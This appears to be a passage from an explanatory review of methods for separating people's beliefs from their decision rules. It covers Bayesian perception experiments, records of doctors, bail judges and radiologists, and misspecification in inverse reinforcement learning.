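Ruth might not have a prior or a loss function. *A nonlinear updating algorithm captures suboptimal inference* points out that simpler procedures can also produce the behaviour of an ideal Bayesian in most experiments. A participant who received feedback after each trial could learn to answer 765 ms whenever an interval felt like 800 ms, without learning which intervals were common.

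Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, designed an experiment to distinguish these possibilities. In the study of colour, metamers are lights of different composition that look the same. Prior–cost metamers are different combinations of a prior and a cost (or loss) for which the same responses are best. The researchers switched from one combination to another and observed whether people's behaviour was sensitive to the change.

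Suppose an experimenter trains a participant on Ruth's intervals and penalties, then switches to Tom's. If the participant has learned only which answers to give, she has no reason to change them, because they are still the best ones. If she has learned the prior and the cost separately, she has to revise both, and her answers will change for a while if she revises one faster than the other. For example, if she has learned the new intervals but not the new penalty, she will answer 783 ms instead of 765 ms when an interval feels like 800 ms, then return to 765 ms once she has learned the penalty too.

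Sohn and Jazayeri applied the test to interval timing and visuomotor rotation, two tasks that researchers had traditionally explained with Bayesian models. In visuomotor rotation, a cursor moves at an angle to the participant's hand, and she has to correct for it. The results supported separate priors and costs in the timing task, but not in the rotation task.

A good fit therefore doesn't show that a person has the beliefs in the model. Whether they do also affects predictions. If the common rotations became rare, someone with a separate prior could work out a new response from the new frequencies, while someone who had learned only the responses would have to relearn them by trial and error.

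### When the components can be recovered

Acerbi and colleagues examined particular experiments with a limited number of trials. In *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026) instead ask what an experimenter could learn with enough trials. *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition*, the 2025 preprint of the same work, contrasts their results with the "pessimistic picture often painted in previous research".

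In the model, a stimulus θ, such as the angle of a bar, produces an internal signal m = F(θ) + noise. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. F is called the encoding. Where F is steep, similar angles produce clearly different signals. The precision at each angle is the Fisher information, J(θ) = F′(θ)² ÷ σ². When the noise is small, 1/J is roughly the variance of the sensory error in squared degrees.

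#### From scattered answers to precision

The first step is to estimate the precision from how much a person's answers vary. Suppose her sensory errors have a standard deviation of 2°, and she repeatedly judges two bars whose angles differ by 1°. She will give the larger answer to the bar with the larger angle about 64% of the time. If the standard deviation were 4°, this would fall to 57%. The prior and loss affect her answers, but they don't affect these percentages, because a larger signal still leads to a larger answer. The experimenter can therefore measure the precision without knowing the prior or the loss.

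#### From average errors to the prior

The second step uses the average error, or bias. For a person who minimises squared errors, Hahn and colleagues show that when the noise is small

bias(θ) ≈ (1/J) × (log prior)′ + (1/J)′

where the dash means the rate of change with the angle. The first term describes a pull towards angles the person thinks are common. The second describes a push towards angles where her senses are less precise. Suppose that at one angle the sensory variance is 4 and grows by 0.1 per degree, while the logarithm of the prior grows by 0.05 per degree in the same direction. Her answers will then be off by 4 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.3° on average. An experimenter who has measured the variance and the bias can subtract the 0.1 and solve for the slope of the prior.

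This calculation requires a known loss function. Hahn and colleagues consider losses equal to the size of the error raised to a power p, so that p = 1 gives absolute errors and p = 2 gives squared errors. With p = 4, the push towards imprecise angles is one and a half times as strong. An experimenter who wrongly assumed p = 4 would subtract 0.15 instead of 0.1, and conclude that the logarithm of the prior grows by 0.0375 per degree instead of 0.05. In general, if the noise is small and the same in every trial, a person with prior₁ and power p₁ behaves like one with power p₂ and

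prior₂(θ) ∝ prior₁(θ) × J(θ)^((p₂ − p₁)/4)

Suppose a person thinks all angles are equally common, minimises squared errors (p = 2) and is twice as good at noticing small changes near vertical as near diagonal. Her Fisher information is then four times as high near vertical. An experimenter who assumed p = 4 would conclude that she thinks vertical bars are twice as common as diagonal ones. He would infer that she thinks they are eight times as common if he assumed p = 8, and about a third as common if he assumed that she minded all errors equally. All these models fit about equally well. If her Fisher information were the same at every angle, the experimenter would recover the right prior whichever power he chose.

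#### Why several noise levels help

An experimenter can increase sensory noise by showing a bar more briefly or at lower contrast. Hahn and colleagues prove that two noise levels are usually enough to recover the encoding, the prior and the power p, with errors that shrink as the noise decreases. Under the approximate formula for the bias, doubling the noise variance doubles the bias, whatever the loss. The exact bias departs from this proportion in a way that usually depends on the loss, and the experimenter needs at least two noise levels to detect the departure.

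He doesn't need to know how large either noise level is, or assume any particular formula for the prior or the encoding. The proof does require that:

- the stimulus is a single quantity that the experimenter knows
- the prior and the encoding are smooth
- the noise is small, follows a bell curve on the internal scale and differs between conditions, while the encoding stays the same
- the loss is a power of the size of the error
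- the person follows Bayes' rule and knows how noisy her own senses are.

Some models remain unidentifiable even then. Hahn and colleagues prove that these models have "measure zero", which means that a prior and encoding drawn independently at random would almost certainly not produce one. But one of them is a standard model of timing, in which errors grow in proportion to the interval and the prior is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Ruth and Tom both fit this model, and they agree for every value of w, so making their senses noisier would not separate them. Hahn and colleagues suggest training participants on a different distribution of intervals. In their simulations, a prior with two peaks made the loss identifiable, but they leave testing this on people to future work.

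#### Simulations and data

With a known loss and little noise, 1,000 simulated trials were enough to recover the basic shape of the prior and the encoding. Even 40,000 trials did not always identify an unknown loss when there was only one noise level. Using four noise levels instead of one may help more than doubling the number of trials.

Hahn and colleagues also analysed an experiment by de Gardelle and others, in which people reproduced the angle of a pattern they had seen for between 20 ms and one second. When 2,000 trials all came from a single duration, the log-likelihoods of the best and worst values of p usually differed by less than 5 points. When the same number of trials came from two durations with very different precision, the difference could exceed 20 points.

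The prior estimated from all 9,936 trials was nearly uniform, which matches the angles the experimenters showed. The estimated precision matched separate measurements of the smallest differences people can notice. These matches are good evidence for the method because neither the true frequencies nor the separate measurements were used to fit the model. A high power such as p = 8 also fit the data better, which means that people mainly avoided large errors, but the researchers had no independent measurement to check this.

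The assumption about the loss may be the weakest. In *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs*, Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (2026) reanalysed several published experiments. Asymmetric costs, which penalise errors more in one direction than the other, always described people's behaviour better than squared errors did. Most of the best models also included a cost for movement effort. Hahn and colleagues' theorem covers neither kind of cost, and they acknowledge that asymmetric losses could cause further problems. However, Niehues and colleagues found that data with several levels of perceptual uncertainty could separate priors from costs even when the costs included effort, so the practical advice seems to apply more widely than the theorem.

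### Why the pessimistic and optimistic results are compatible

Acerbi and colleagues' formula describes a person's answer to a single impression, and allows the prior, likelihood and loss to take almost any form. Hahn and colleagues restrict the loss to one family and assume that the likelihood matches the person's actual sensory noise. They can then measure that noise from the scatter of the person's answers, which Acerbi and colleagues' formula doesn't use. Both groups find that the prior and loss are hard to separate at a single noise level.

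Hahn and colleagues also seem to disagree with Acerbi and colleagues about motor noise. They prove that it does no harm, but their theorem covers motor noise of a constant size and assumes plenty of trials. In Acerbi and colleagues' timing example, the motor noise grows with the interval, as the sensory noise does, and there are only 1,000 trials.

### What carries over to the doctors

It is reasonable to assume that people know how noisy their own senses are, since they have used them all their lives. Kwon and colleagues made the same assumption about their simulated firefly catcher. For Doctor A, the equivalent assumption would be that she knows the test's error rates, but the observer is trying to find out whether she does.

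Without this assumption, using several noise levels no longer helps in the same way. The nearest equivalent for the doctors would be several tests of different accuracy. As with a single new test, these would let the observer tell Doctor A from Doctor B only if the observer knew what the doctors believed about at least one of the tests.

Variability in responses also means something different in the perception experiments, where the scatter in a person's answers to the same bar shows how imprecisely she saw it. The observer of the doctors sees the same test results they do, so differences in a doctor's actions after identical results show how consistently she applies her decision rule, not how informative she thinks the test is.

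Medical records also contain less information about each decision, because a choice between testing again and declaring a patient healthy or sick reveals less than an answer on a continuous scale. Hahn and colleagues find that even when a person only compares two stimuli, the experimenter may need three noise levels instead of two, and probably more trials. Their theory doesn't cover hidden states that fall into separate categories, such as healthy and sick. It also treats each trial separately, whereas a doctor's decision to test again affects what she will learn next.

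The distinction between forming a belief and acting on it carries over to sequences. *Observing the Observer (I)* (Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues, 2010) models people who continuously update their beliefs. It separates a "perceptual model", which describes how a person represents the hidden state, from a "response model", which predicts what she does as a result. These correspond to the belief update and the decision rule, but the data may not be enough to tell them apart.

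Acerbi and colleagues' method of testing an experiment in advance can be adapted to check this. The observer could take Doctor A as the reference, calculate how probable each possible record would be under her model and under Doctor B's, and see how many patients it would take to tell the two doctors apart. The calculation doesn't require the patients' true states, but its result depends on the observer's guess about the form of the decision rule. Enough patients would distinguish the doctors if they follow Interpole's rule, but no number of patients would if their choices depend only on log-odds.

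## When is a log of past decisions enough?

To separate a doctor's beliefs from her decision rule, a log should record everything she knew at each decision and include some event that changed her beliefs by a known amount without changing her preferences. Adding more patients doesn't always help, so an observer should check for both first. Hospital and court records rarely have both, so economists who study doctors and judges have worked out what they can still learn from incomplete records.

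### What the log has to contain

The log must include every observation the agent used and when she saw it. Suppose Doctor A, who overrates the test, sends a patient home at noon after two negative results, and a positive result from a third sample arrives that evening. If the log gives only dates, the observer may assume that she had seen all three results. She would then have been 82% sure that the patient was healthy, so he would wrongly conclude that she sends patients home when she is 82% sure, although she actually requires 90%.

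The recorded action must also be the agent's own choice. If somebody else's timetable determines who has a scan, as it probably did for many of the Alzheimer's patients, the fitted decision rule describes the timetable.

A log of past decisions is enough only if the evidence behind them varies and some of it is mixed. If a clinic refers every patient to a specialist after the first positive result, its doctors only ever act on unbroken runs of negatives. A doctor who always sends patients home after two negatives may think the test misses 20% of the sick and require 90% certainty that a patient is healthy. She may also think it misses 40% and require 69%, or think it misses 5% and require 99%. Mixed results would at least show how much weight she gives a positive result relative to a negative one.

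The observer also needs to know the agent's starting belief, or to have records long enough for that belief to stop mattering. It never stops mattering for our doctors' patients, because their state doesn't change. Doctor C usually starts out 75% sure that a patient is healthy and must be 96.4% sure to send them home, which always leads to the same actions as Doctor A's. But suppose the log identifies patients from a ward where both doctors know that a quarter of the patients are sick. The doctors now start from the same belief, and Doctor A sends a patient home after one negative result while Doctor C waits for two.

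Finally, something has to change beliefs but not preferences. Suppose that on 1 March the hospital tells its doctors that the test is wrong 40% of the time for both sick and healthy patients, and they believe it. In February, Doctor A sent patients home after two negatives. So did Doctor B, who gave each result half as much weight as Doctor A but required only 75% certainty. In March, Doctor A needs six negatives and Doctor B needs three. The observer can calculate from this that Doctor A requires between 88% and 92% certainty and Doctor B between 69% and 77%. Since two negatives were enough for Doctor A in February, she must have been giving each one more than two and a half times its proper weight.

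This works only if the notice didn't affect how much the doctors mind missing a case. If it alarmed them into demanding more certainty, the observer would overestimate how strict they had been in February.

### A sign that nobody wrote down

Doctors notice things that they don't record. Suppose Doctor A sees a sign that is three times as likely in sick patients as in healthy ones. After two negative tests, she would normally put the odds of disease at 1 to 9. The sign triples them to 3 to 9, so she puts the chance of disease at 25% instead of 10%. She tests again, and after a third negative result she is again 90% sure the patient is healthy and sends the patient home.

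The log records only three negatives and a discharge. An observer who knows that she requires 90% certainty would conclude that she distrusts negative results and thinks the test misses up to 29% of sick people. If he instead knew that she assumes a miss rate of 20%, he would conclude that she is too cautious and requires up to 96% certainty. Either way, he would mistake a reasonable response to the sign for a fault.

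The sign causes a different error if only some patients have it. Suppose it appears in 30% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. About 16% of the patients with two negative results then have the sign. Doctor A keeps testing these patients and sends the other 84% home, and nothing in the log explains the difference. Interpole would model the difference as inconsistency by estimating too low an inverse temperature η, and more records would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

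If the observer later learned which patients were sick, he could tell that Doctor A had known something that wasn't in the records. Among patients with two negative results, 57% of those she kept testing were sick, compared with 26% of those she sent home, even though their records were identical when she decided.

### When only some outcomes are known

The decision often determines whether anyone learns the outcome. After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial, based on how likely he is to return to court. The log shows whether released defendants returned, but nobody knows what the detained ones would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also occurs in medicine, where a doctor may learn whether a patient had a heart attack only by ordering a test.

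Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants who look alike on paper. She releases 70, and 14 of them (20%) fail to appear in court. She saw the defendants in person and may have detained the least reliable, so an observer who assumes that 20% of the other 30 would also have failed to appear could wrongly call their detention excessive.

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) deals with this by comparing judges. A rota largely determines which judge hears a case, so judges who work the same shifts in the same courtroom see similar defendants. Suppose a more lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 similar defendants, and 18 fail to appear. Anywhere from none to all of the other 10 might have failed to appear, so between 18 and 28 of the 100 would fail to appear if everyone were released. The same range applies to the first judge's defendants. Of those she released,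 14 failed to appear, so between 4 and 14 of the 30 she detained (13% to 47%) would have failed to appear if released.

An observer could get a single number by extrapolating. In this example, extending a straight line through the two judges' results gives an estimate that 20 of the 100 would fail to appear if a judge released everyone. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, also use the assignment of judges to estimate the average risk of misconduct for white and Black defendants. They find that two-thirds of the gap in release rates between the two groups in New York is due to unequal treatment of defendants with the same risk. They designed their measure to cover unequal treatment from any source, so it doesn't distinguish a prejudiced judge from one who misjudges the risk. In the working-paper version of the 2024 article, Rambachan (2022)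 warns that this kind of extrapolation may depend heavily on the shape of the curve if no judge releases nearly everyone.

### Testing a judge without knowing what she saw

Rambachan's test allows for unrecorded information of any kind. A judge can make two errors: she can detain someone who would have appeared, at a cost c₀, or release someone who fails to appear, at a cost c₁. She minimises her expected cost if she releases a defendant whenever she thinks the risk of failing to appear is at most

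t = c₀ ÷ (c₀ + c₁)

The judge's threshold t may depend in any way on a few characteristics that the observer lists, such as the defendant's race and age. This allows for prejudice or for leniency towards the young. Everything else, including the defendant's criminal record and whatever the judge notices in the courtroom, may affect only the judge's estimate of the risk. This assumption is an exclusion restriction on preferences. Judges may differ in their thresholds, in what they notice and in how informative those observations are.

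The test asks whether such a judge could have made the observed decisions with accurate beliefs. Here "accurate" means that, among defendants with the same recorded characteristics, her beliefs match the actual frequencies. She released only people whose risk she put at t or less, so the released defendants in any group must fail to appear at a rate of t or less. By the same reasoning, the detained defendants in any group would have failed to appear at a rate of t or more. For defendants of the same race and age, therefore:

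highest failure rate among released defendants in any group ≤ lowest failure rate among detained defendants in any group

The observer can't calculate the detained defendants' rate, so he uses the upper limit from the comparison of judges, which was 47% in the example above. Suppose those 100 defendants had short criminal records, and that the same judge released defendants with long records, 50% of whom failed to appear. Her threshold would have to be at most 47% for the first group and at least 50% for the second, so no single threshold fits, however much she learned about the defendants in court.

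Rambachan proves that the exclusion restriction and some limit on the missing outcomes are both necessary. Without the exclusion restriction, a judge's decisions could be explained by a higher threshold for people with long records. Without a limit on the missing outcomes, an observer couldn't rule out that everyone she detained would have failed to appear and that she knew it.

### Bail judges in New York

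*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) describes the application in detail. The data cover arrests from November 2008 to November 2013. About 569,000 cases heard by 265 judges met the criteria for inclusion. Rambachan and Ludwig tested the 25 judges with the most cases, who heard 243,118 in total.

Even this wasn't enough to compare every combination of recorded characteristics, because there were more than 134,000 combinations, with about four cases in each. Rambachan and Ludwig therefore trained an algorithm to predict failure to appear from cases that other judges had decided, and used its predictions to sort defendants into ten risk groups. They then tested each judge under four assumptions about her preferences. With 25 tests at the usual 5% level, about one judge would fail by chance even if all had accurate beliefs, so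 the last column shows the results after correcting for this.

| What may affect the judge's threshold | Judges who fail the test | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| None of the defendant's characteristics | 12 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Race | 12 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Race and age | 12 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 14 of 25 | 8 of 25 |

The main result, that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes, comes from the 5 in the last column and applies to the 25 busiest judges. It is a lower bound because a judge who passes may still have false beliefs that the test can't detect. In theory, passing should be easier when more characteristics may affect a judge's threshold, so the rise to 8 in the last row probably comes from the different grouping of defendants.

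When Rambachan and Ludwig counted re-arrest as well as failure to appear, at least 64% of the judges failed the test. This figure is harder to interpret as evidence of false beliefs, because New York asked judges to consider only the risk of failing to appear. A judge who followed this instruction and predicted that risk perfectly could still fail a test that includes re-arrest.

#### What kind of mistake

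The method also indicates the direction of the errors. A judge with false beliefs acts like an accurate judge whose threshold changes from group to group. Suppose she releases defendants from the safest group only if their true risk is below 20%, but those from the riskiest group if it is below 50%. In odds, these limits are 1 to 4 and 1 to 1. If her actual threshold is the same for both groups, she must be underestimating the ratio of the riskiest group's odds to the safest group's by a factor of four.

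The judges who failed the test didn't distinguish enough between defendants with low and high predicted risk. Every judge whose data showed the direction of the error made this mistake. The largest inconsistencies all involved the two safest or two riskiest groups, and mostly concerned Black defendants.

This does not determine what a judge believes about any one group. If the true risks in two groups are 80% and 20%, a judge who puts them at 67% and 33% and a judge who puts them at 75% and 43% both underestimate the ratio of the odds by a factor of four. The second judge thinks everyone is riskier than the first does, but if she also tolerates more risk, they make the same decisions. Doctors A and C are indistinguishable for the same reason.

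#### How far to trust the result

Failing the test means that the judge's beliefs are inaccurate or that the exclusion restriction is false. For example, a judge may be reluctant to detain single parents, who may also find it harder to get to court. Her threshold would then depend on something the researchers excluded, and she could fail the test even if her beliefs were accurate. The results barely change when the researchers allow race, age or the seriousness of the charge to affect her threshold, but this check doesn't cover characteristics that nobody recorded.

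The comparison of judges is also weaker for young Black defendants. Rambachan checked whether lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants, and this was the only subgroup for which the checks did not support that. The differences were small, but they matter because most of the largest inconsistencies concerned Black defendants. Rambachan and Ludwig also found that many judges failed under a different approach, which assumes a limit on how many times riskier detained defendants are than released ones.

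The judges' unrecorded information seems to have been useful. Rambachan calculated what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who failed the test. If it decided only the cases with the highest and lowest predicted risk, the results were at least as good as the judges' own, however the two errors were weighted against each other. If it decided all their cases, the results were up to 25% worse under some weightings, on a measure that assumes the worst about the missing outcomes, possibly because these judges learned things in court about medium-risk defendants that weren't in the algorithm's data. New York changed its bail law in 2019, so these results may not describe its judges today.

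### What studies of physicians can separate

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) studies how doctors decide whether to test emergency patients for a heart attack. It uses an algorithm to predict each patient's risk from medical records, and finds that doctors test many patients with a low predicted risk, who benefit little, and fail to test many with a high predicted risk, some of whom later become seriously ill or die.

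A doctor who tests low-risk patients while skipping high-risk ones is ranking her patients wrongly, which suggests that her beliefs are at fault. Excess caution alone might lead her to test everyone with a risk above 1% when 5% would be sensible, but she would not skip a patient whose risk was 20%. If she were only too relaxed, she would skip some patients she should test, but would not test those at 1%.

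Selective labels arise here because untested patients have no test result, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer look at what happened to these patients later. Rambachan notes that they also compare days of the week, because staffing affects how many tests a hospital can run. If similar patients arrive on busy and quiet days, the observer can compare the results of testing more of them and testing fewer.

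The main assumption is that the benefit of a correct decision is the same for every patient. A doctor might correctly judge that a patient is at high risk but reasonably decide not to test him because he is too frail for the treatment that would follow. In the data, she would look like a doctor who had underestimated the risk.

#### Skill among radiologists

*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) studies why radiologists differ so much in how often they diagnose pneumonia. Some may worry more about missing it, and others may be worse at reading X-rays. To see how a log can separate these explanations, suppose that two radiologists each examine 100 patients, and that 10 in each set have pneumonia.

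| | First radiologist | Second radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Patients diagnosed with pneumonia | 12 | 15 |
| Cases missed | 2 | 3 |
| Correct diagnoses | 8 | 7 |
| False alarms | 4 | 8 |

The second radiologist diagnoses more patients than the first but also misses more cases, so she must be less accurate. If she were just as skilled and only more cautious, she would miss fewer.

Here the missing outcomes are instead those of the diagnosed patients. Because they are treated, it may never become clear whether they needed treatment, whereas a missed case may come to light when the patient returns still ill. The observer can calculate the last two rows only if the two radiologists' patients are comparable and he knows, or can put bounds on, how many have pneumonia.

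According to SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Chan and Gentzkow are senior fellows, the study analysed more than 4 million potential cases of pneumonia. Skill, meaning diagnostic accuracy, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases. Separating skill from caution relies on more assumptions than Rambachan's test does, because the model specifies a mathematical form for what radiologists can see.

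A radiologist can have low skill without a biased belief, because she may know that she reads X-rays poorly and allow for it. She overrates her evidence as Doctor A does only if she thinks she reads them well. A radiologist's caution may also reflect either how common she thinks the disease is or how much she fears missing it, as with Doctors A and C.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found errors in radiologists' belief updates more directly, by experiment. They controlled whether radiologists saw an AI system's predictions and background information about the patient. The radiologists gave the AI predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow that triples the odds of disease, and the AI system flags the same shadow. If its prediction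 adds nothing new, the odds should stay at three times their original value, but a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence could raise them to nine times that value. An ordinary log wouldn't show this error, because it doesn't record what the radiologist saw or how far it overlapped with the AI system's evidence.

### Agents who learn while the log is recorded

All these methods assume that each decision-maker's beliefs about the evidence stay the same, but a log can cover years. Suppose Doctor A gradually discovers how inaccurate the test is. She sends patients home after two negatives in the first year and after six in the last. A model with one fixed belief about the test would put that belief somewhere between her early and late ones, and her decisions would look erratic.

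Fitting the model separately to early and late records would reveal the change, and mixed test results can help explain it. The weight Doctor A gives a positive result relative to a negative one rises from 0.63 to 1 if she has learned the true error rates, but stays at 0.63 if she has only become more cautious.

Chan, Curth and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inverse Online Learning*, model such changes directly. Their example is a clinician deciding whether to accept a donated liver for a patient. In the model, she predicts how much the transplant would help by adding up features of the patient and the organ, each multiplied by a weight. The probability that she accepts is

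1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α × (perceived benefit − β)))

where β is the benefit she requires and α is how consistently she applies this requirement. After each decision she sees an outcome, and a neural network estimates how her past experience changes the weights. The network does not assume Bayes' rule, so it can represent someone who overreacts to a recent death.

Selective labels are less of a problem here. The observer can reconstruct what the clinician learned without knowing what would have happened if she had decided differently, because she never finds that out either. But her beliefs may stay wrong for the same reason. If she wrongly thinks a certain kind of liver is useless and always refuses it, she will never see one succeed.

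The method requires the log to contain all the information the clinician had, so she cannot have relied on unrecorded signs. It also assumes that she favours whichever action she thinks will lead to the better outcome. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption can generally be verified. Under the second, any change in her behaviour counts as a change in belief. The scale of the perceived benefits is arbitrary, because doubling the benefits and β while halving α leaves every probability the same.

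Chan and colleagues applied the method to records of liver offers in the United States. MELD, a score for how ill a patient is, was introduced in 2002 and was at first the main factor in the estimated decisions, but its importance then fell. They explain that clinicians became less willing to rely on one score, and that some turned down offers for very sick patients in the hope of a better match. The second reason is a change of strategy, because a clinician can hold out for a better liver without thinking that the present one would help any less. The model treats each offer as a separate choice, so it would infer that the clinician saw less benefit in the transplant.

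The model predicted acceptances slightly better than a neural network with a fixed policy (AUROC 0.82 versus 0.80). This is reasonable evidence that behaviour changed over time, but changes in staff or treatment could produce the same improvement in prediction without anyone learning from experience.

### Treating many people as one

Chan and colleagues' data only allowed them to model whole transplant centres, not individual clinicians. If a cautious surgeon retires and a bolder one replaces her, it looks as if the centre's clinicians have changed their minds.

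Pooling different people's decisions can cause errors even if nobody changes. Suppose two doctors with the same beliefs share a clinic's patients equally. One sends patients home after one negative result and the other after three. In the combined log, half the patients go home after one negative. The rest are all the stricter doctor's patients, so none go home after a second negative and all go home after a third. No sensible rule based on one person's belief would produce this pattern, and a model of a single doctor would probably treat it as random error.

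The same thing can happen in courts. One judge may detain anyone whose risk of failing to appear is above 20%, while another releases anyone whose risk is below 50%. The first may detain low-risk defendants of whom 25% would have failed to appear, and the second may release high-risk defendants of whom 40% do. A combined log makes it look as if one judge had ranked the two groups wrongly, although both judges have accurate beliefs. Rambachan makes this criticism of an earlier study of New York by Kleinberg and others, which compared the judges' pooled decisions with an algorithm's. Attributing the difference to mistaken predictions requires assuming that all the judges had the same preferences and private information, so Rambachan tests each judge separately.

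### A checklist

Each row of the table is a requirement, and the least favourable answer determines what the observer can learn from the log. "Bounds" means that the observer can rule out some combinations of belief and decision rule, or show that some beliefs must be wrong, without finding the exact values. Full separation also requires that the agent's decisions depend consistently on her beliefs.

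| What to check | Full separation | Bounds | No separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information the agent used | The log has all of it, with times | Some is missing, but the log has outcomes for some cases, and comparable cases went to different decision-makers | Some is missing, and nothing limits what it could have been |
| Who chose the action | The agent | The agent in some cases, which the log identifies | A timetable or another person, in cases the log doesn't identify |
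| Sequences of evidence | Many, including mixed ones | A few mixed ones | Only unbroken runs of the same result |
| Starting belief | Known | Unknown, but the hidden state changes and the records are long | Unknown, with a hidden state that never changes and nothing to fix the stakes |
| Stability | One agent whose beliefs about the evidence stay fixed, or change at known dates | One agent who learns gradually | Several agents whom the log doesn't distinguish |
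| Something that changes beliefs but not preferences | Yes, and its effect on beliefs is known | Yes, but the size of its effect is unknown | No, every recorded factor may affect both |

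## What happens when the model of the agent is wrong, and how can one check?

An observer who fits the wrong model can draw wrong conclusions even from a log that meets every requirement on the checklist. Misspecification, a mismatch between the fitted model and the process that produced the behaviour, differs from the ambiguity between Doctors A and B. In that case, two explanations fit equally well and more data cannot distinguish them, but a careful observer can notice that the estimate won't settle. With a misspecified model, the estimate may become more precise as data accumulate and still be wrong.

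Suppose Doctor D knows that the test is wrong 40% of the time for both sick and healthy patients, and requires 90% certainty before she sends anyone home. She is also overworked and ignores every second result. She needs to count six negatives, so a patient who keeps testing negative goes home after the eleventh result. An observer knows that she requires 90% certainty, but assumes that she uses every result and that she believes the two error rates are equal. To explain why ten negatives don't convince her and eleven do, he must conclude that she thinks the test is wrong between 44.5% and 45% of the time. If her stopping point varied a little between patients, more records would narrow his estimate around 45% without bringing it closer to 40%. He would advise the hospital to tell her that the test is more accurate than she thinks, when she already knows its accuracy and needs to read the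 results she skips.

### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

An observer who doesn't know which bias to expect could try to learn it from the data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to infer an agent's rewards and its way of planning together. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this is impossible without assumptions, so Shah and colleagues first assumed that the agent plans in the same way in similar environments. The observer still can't distinguish an agent that seeks a reward from one that avoids its opposite. They therefore also assumed either that the observer knows the agent's rewards in some tasks or that the agent is close to optimal.

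The researchers represented the agent's planning with a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and computes the probability of each move. In the version with known rewards, they trained the network on 7,000 tasks, then held it fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained the agent's behaviour in another 1,000. In the other version, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to match 8,000 examples of the biased agent's behaviour.

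The simulated agents moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Two agents discounted hyperbolically, one naive and one sophisticated, like those of Evans and colleagues. A third looked only a few steps ahead, a fourth was overconfident that its moves would work, a fifth was underconfident, and a sixth had no bias. Shah and colleagues ran each agent with and without random error. They scored each method by planning optimally for the rewards it had inferred and measuring the true reward this plan earned, as a percentage of the maximum. The table averages their results over the six agents in each group.

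| How the observer models the agent's planning | Agents without random error | Agents with random error |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on an optimal agent | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained on an unbiased agent with random error | 75% | 85% |
| Network that learns the bias, some rewards known | 87% | 92% |
| Network that learns the bias, no rewards known | 84% to 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner with no bias | 96% | 48% |

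Learning the bias was the safest choice overall, but for agents that made no random errors it did no better than assuming they were optimal. It succeeded most clearly with hyperbolic discounters that also made random errors. When some rewards were known, it scored about 99% for these agents, compared with 75% to 77% for the better of the two assumptions.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. For the unbiased agent without random error, the exact planner scored 98% and the learned planners scored 86% to 87%. The averages support a narrower conclusion, because the exact planner did badly when agents made random errors. In these experiments, ignoring randomness hurt performance more than ignoring a systematic bias did.

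### Which errors are harmless?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this question mathematically for agents that can see the state. In the usual model of random error, where an action's probability is proportional to exp(βQ), misjudging the agent's consistency β is harmless because it only rescales the inferred reward. If an agent is twice as consistent as the observer thinks, the observer infers rewards twice as large but still ranks every way of behaving correctly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a limit on how far from optimal such an agent can look. The limit grows with the square of the error in β, so it is 25 times as high for a 50% error as for a 10% error.

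An observer who assumes the agent never errs has no such protection. Skalse and Abate prove that this model tolerates no misspecification, which is consistent with the 47% score in the table.

Misjudging how consistently an agent chooses matters more when the aim is to separate its beliefs from its decisions, because a wrong value of η, the inverse temperature in Interpole, can make Doctor A look like Doctor B.

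#### Small errors with large effects

Errors in the discount factor or in the model of the world attributed to the agent are more dangerous. Suppose an agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.90 per step and doesn't care whether it passes through a certain room. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.91 could infer a reward of 910 for entering the room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later, because the penalty, discounted by 0.91, cancels the reward. But with the agent's actual discount factor, the penalty is worth only 900 on entry, so each visit is worth 10. If the things the agent really cares about are worth about 1 each, a robot that acted on the inferred rewards would spend its time entering and leaving the room.

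With larger bonuses, an even smaller error in the discount factor would do the same damage. False assumptions about probabilities have a similar effect. A gamble that wins or loses 1,000 has an expected value of 0 at even odds, but 20 if the chance of winning is 51%. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where functions at a distance of 0.5 have almost nothing in common. They prove that any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, can put the inferred reward function at least that far from the true one.

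This is a worst case, because a method that favours small rewards would be unlikely to assign 910 and 1,000 to a room that the agent ignores. They also prove that a tiny change in the agent's behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward, but their proof uses agents that are almost indifferent between all outcomes, and they acknowledge such agents may be rare.

#### A more optimistic result

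Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) begin *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* with a similar warning. When actions are continuous, like the setting of a dial, an observer can infer a very wrong reward even if his model of the person is almost exactly right. In their constructed example, the person has an odd tendency to choose exactly the settings that appear in the record. This tendency covers such narrow ranges of settings that it hardly changes her overall behaviour, but the observer sees only choices within those ranges.

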